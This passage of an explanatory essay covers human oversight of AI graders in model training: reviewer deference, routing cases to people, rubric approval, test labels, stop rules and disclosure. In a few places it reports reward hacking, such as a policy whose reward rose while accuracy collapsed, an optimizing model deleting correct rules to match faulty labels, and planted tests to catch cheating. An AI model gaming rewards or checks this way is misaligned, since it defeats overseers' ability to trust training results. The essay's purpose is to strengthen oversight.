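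A single grader's consistency also makes its errors easier to correct than those of a thousand labellers with different misunderstandings. If the grader misreads a criterion, it probably does so in thousands of answers, and developers can fix every case by changing one prompt. But they first have to find the error, and asking another model is an unreliable way to do that.

### Reviewers who defer to the grader

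People asked to approve a grader's verdicts may accept some they would not have reached on their own. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested a similar arrangement with 410 annotators. Five people assigned themes to each of 200 quotations from community conversations about Covid-19. When annotators worked without help, their majority decisions included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When other annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to 81–87%, whether or not the researchers disclosed that the suggestions came from an AI.

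The reviewed labels also made GPT-4 look much better. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels people chose alone and 0.79 against those they chose after seeing its suggestions, although GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons. Annotators also took longer with the suggestions, spending 66–79 seconds on a quotation instead of 54, partly because they had to rate the suggestions too.

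The themes were open to interpretation, so people may have had good reasons for accepting some suggestions. Specialists might also defer less than these online workers did. But a gold set made this way would hide errors that developers need to find. People should therefore label test answers before they see the grader's verdict.

Google DeepMind gives a similar warning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). If an assistant gives raters the answer with a persuasive explanation, they might always defer to it, which could cancel the benefit of involving them.

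AI graders can also defer to earlier judgements. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an earlier screening can change an agentic grader's verdict, even when the grader can inspect the evidence itself. A second grader meant as an independent check should not see the first one's verdict.

### Which cases should go to people

Human judgement adds most where the AI grader is likely to be wrong and people are likely to be right. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such cases in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Their AI rater checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers against web sources, rating each sentence 50 times. They measured its confidence as the share of valid ratings that agreed with the majority. People recruited online rated the same sentences.

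| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people deciding when its confidence was 62% or less | 89.3% |
| The same, with search results and evidence shown to people | 91.3% |

Only 280 sentences fell below the confidence limit. On those, the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI rater 60.5%. The researchers chose the limit using the same sentences, so the gain from 87.7% to 89.3% may be slightly overstated. The reference labels also came from people, though more careful ones, and any errors they shared with the online raters would make those raters look more accurate than they were.

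Showing people the AI's verdict, confidence and reasoning led them to rely on it too much. Search results and quoted evidence worked better because they helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This benefit disappeared as people gained practice, and help that steered them more strongly towards an answer then made them less accurate. Developers therefore need to retest any assistance from time to time.

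Confidence alone is not enough to decide what people should see. By these figures, the AI rater made about 236 mistakes, and more than half of them (about 125) were in sentences it kept, so no person would have seen them. Sending those sentences to the same people would not have helped, since they were right on about 82% of them and the AI on about 92%. To find mistakes the AI makes confidently, developers need experts with enough time to check a random sample carefully.

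Rao and Callison-Burch found that passing uncertain cases to a second AI grader, rather than a person, raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, even when they chose the confidence limit in hindsight. Jain and colleagues gained 1.6 points from people without assistance, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. People are most valuable where graders share a mistake that a specialist would recognise.

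Besides uncertain cases and a random sample, four kinds of answer deserve human attention:

- **New cases.** A change to the rules, the subject or the grader can make old error rates irrelevant. People should label a fresh set before training continues.
- **Rare cases.** A few wrong verdicts can matter a great deal, as the twelve answers about former capitals showed. Random samples contain too few of them.
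- **Contested cases.** If informed people disagree, a majority label hides the dispute. Whoever is responsible for the policy should settle the rule or leave the criterion out of the reward.
- **High-stakes cases.** These include detailed answers to dangerous questions, where a grading error can do the most harm.

A few reliable answers can also help during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy rewarded according to a model's answers to questions about the policy's solutions. In a long training run, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluating model the known answer for either 1% or 10% of prompts prevented the collapse. These were reasoning tasks with definite answers. People's judgements of open-ended work, such as essays, are less certain, so the same small share might not be enough there.

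### Who writes and approves the rules

Whoever writes the rules has more influence over the policy than any single labeller. Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research. They recommend that in future a larger group of stakeholders develop the principles and adapt them to where and how people will use the model. They did not test whether wider consultation would produce better rules or a better model.

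A short set of principles is practical to put to the public for consultation, but the developer still sets the weights and thresholds, which can change how often a model refuses. The people who approve the rules should therefore also see these settings, with examples of answers that just pass or just fail. Members of the public can judge those examples without understanding the mathematics.

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes that, for factual answers, experts decide which pieces of information matter and the AI only checks whether an answer expresses them. This keeps the experts from anchoring on an AI's verdict and makes the standard easy to inspect. This method is less suitable for qualities such as tone or coherence. For those, Mu and colleagues suggest combining rules with human preferences. For example, a rule could penalise slang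 in an essay, while a reward model trained on people's comparisons scores the essay's coherence.

People often refine their standards as they label, so rules written in advance may need revision. Developers can have experts label a trial batch, discuss their disagreements, revise the rules and relabel the batch before anyone approves the rules. Otherwise, early and late labels may follow different standards.

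Wahi recommends separating the roles. In the system Wahi built after the empty-rubric failure, one model diagnoses a problem, another drafts a change and a third reviews it, but none of them can apply the change. Fixed checks can reject a change after the reviewing model approves it, and that model can't overrule them. Developers could do the same with rubrics by having one person or model draft them, another person approve them, and a different grader or a group of people evaluate the trained policy.

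### Labels kept for testing

A set of human labels must be at least as large as the sample an audit requires. Developers need at least two such sets, one for tuning the grader's prompt and one for testing it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a similar separation, in which human-verified comparisons served as examples for the AI labellers and another human-labelled set provided a check after each round.

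Test labels need checking too. In one of Wahi's systems, a software fault reversed some human decisions about contract clauses, and the optimizing model deleted correct compliance rules to match the reversed decisions. When a grader's verdict differs from the test label, a second person should judge the answer without seeing either.

Developers should also count human labels separately from labels produced by a model imitating people. Wahi's reference scores for code covered 54 collections of files, but engineers had scored only 15 of them. A model tuned to the engineers' scores had labelled the other 39, so agreement with the full set was mostly agreement with that model.

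People can learn a lot during training by reading high-scoring answers. If a new habit appears in 5% of them, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one example. One example may not look suspicious, but a reader who notices it can search the training logs for others, as OpenAI did for mentions of goblins.

### Stopping a run and publishing the checks

The human checks have little effect if nobody can act on them. Before training, developers should name someone who has the authority to stop the run and whose success does not depend on the reward going up. They should also write down the conditions for stopping, such as two consecutive falls in the reference panel's score or a rise in the share of bad answers that the grader accepts. Deciding in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result when the reward looks good.

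Some conditions can work automatically. Wahi plants test cases that no system can pass honestly, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. Wahi's system also abandons a proposed change after three failed attempts and restores the last version that worked. These recommendations come from experience with small test sets, not from a controlled comparison. Still, a training run also needs a saved version to return to.

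To let outsiders judge how much oversight remains, a developer can publish:

- the rules, their weights and who approved them
- which model served as the grader, and whether it also wrote the rubric or evaluated the result
- the grader's error rates for each kind of prompt
- the number of human labels, and whether labellers saw the grader's verdict first
- how often people overruled the grader

OpenAI published much of this for rule-based rewards, including the propositions and the grader's accuracy on each. Most accounts of newer models include far less.

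If reviewers seldom overrule a grader, the grader may be good or the reviewers may be deferring to it, so the last figure needs careful interpretation. Developers can test for deference by secretly adding some deliberately wrong verdicts to the review queue. If reviewers correct only 12 out of 20, they are missing 40% of the planted errors, and their approval of the other verdicts is weak evidence that the grader is good.
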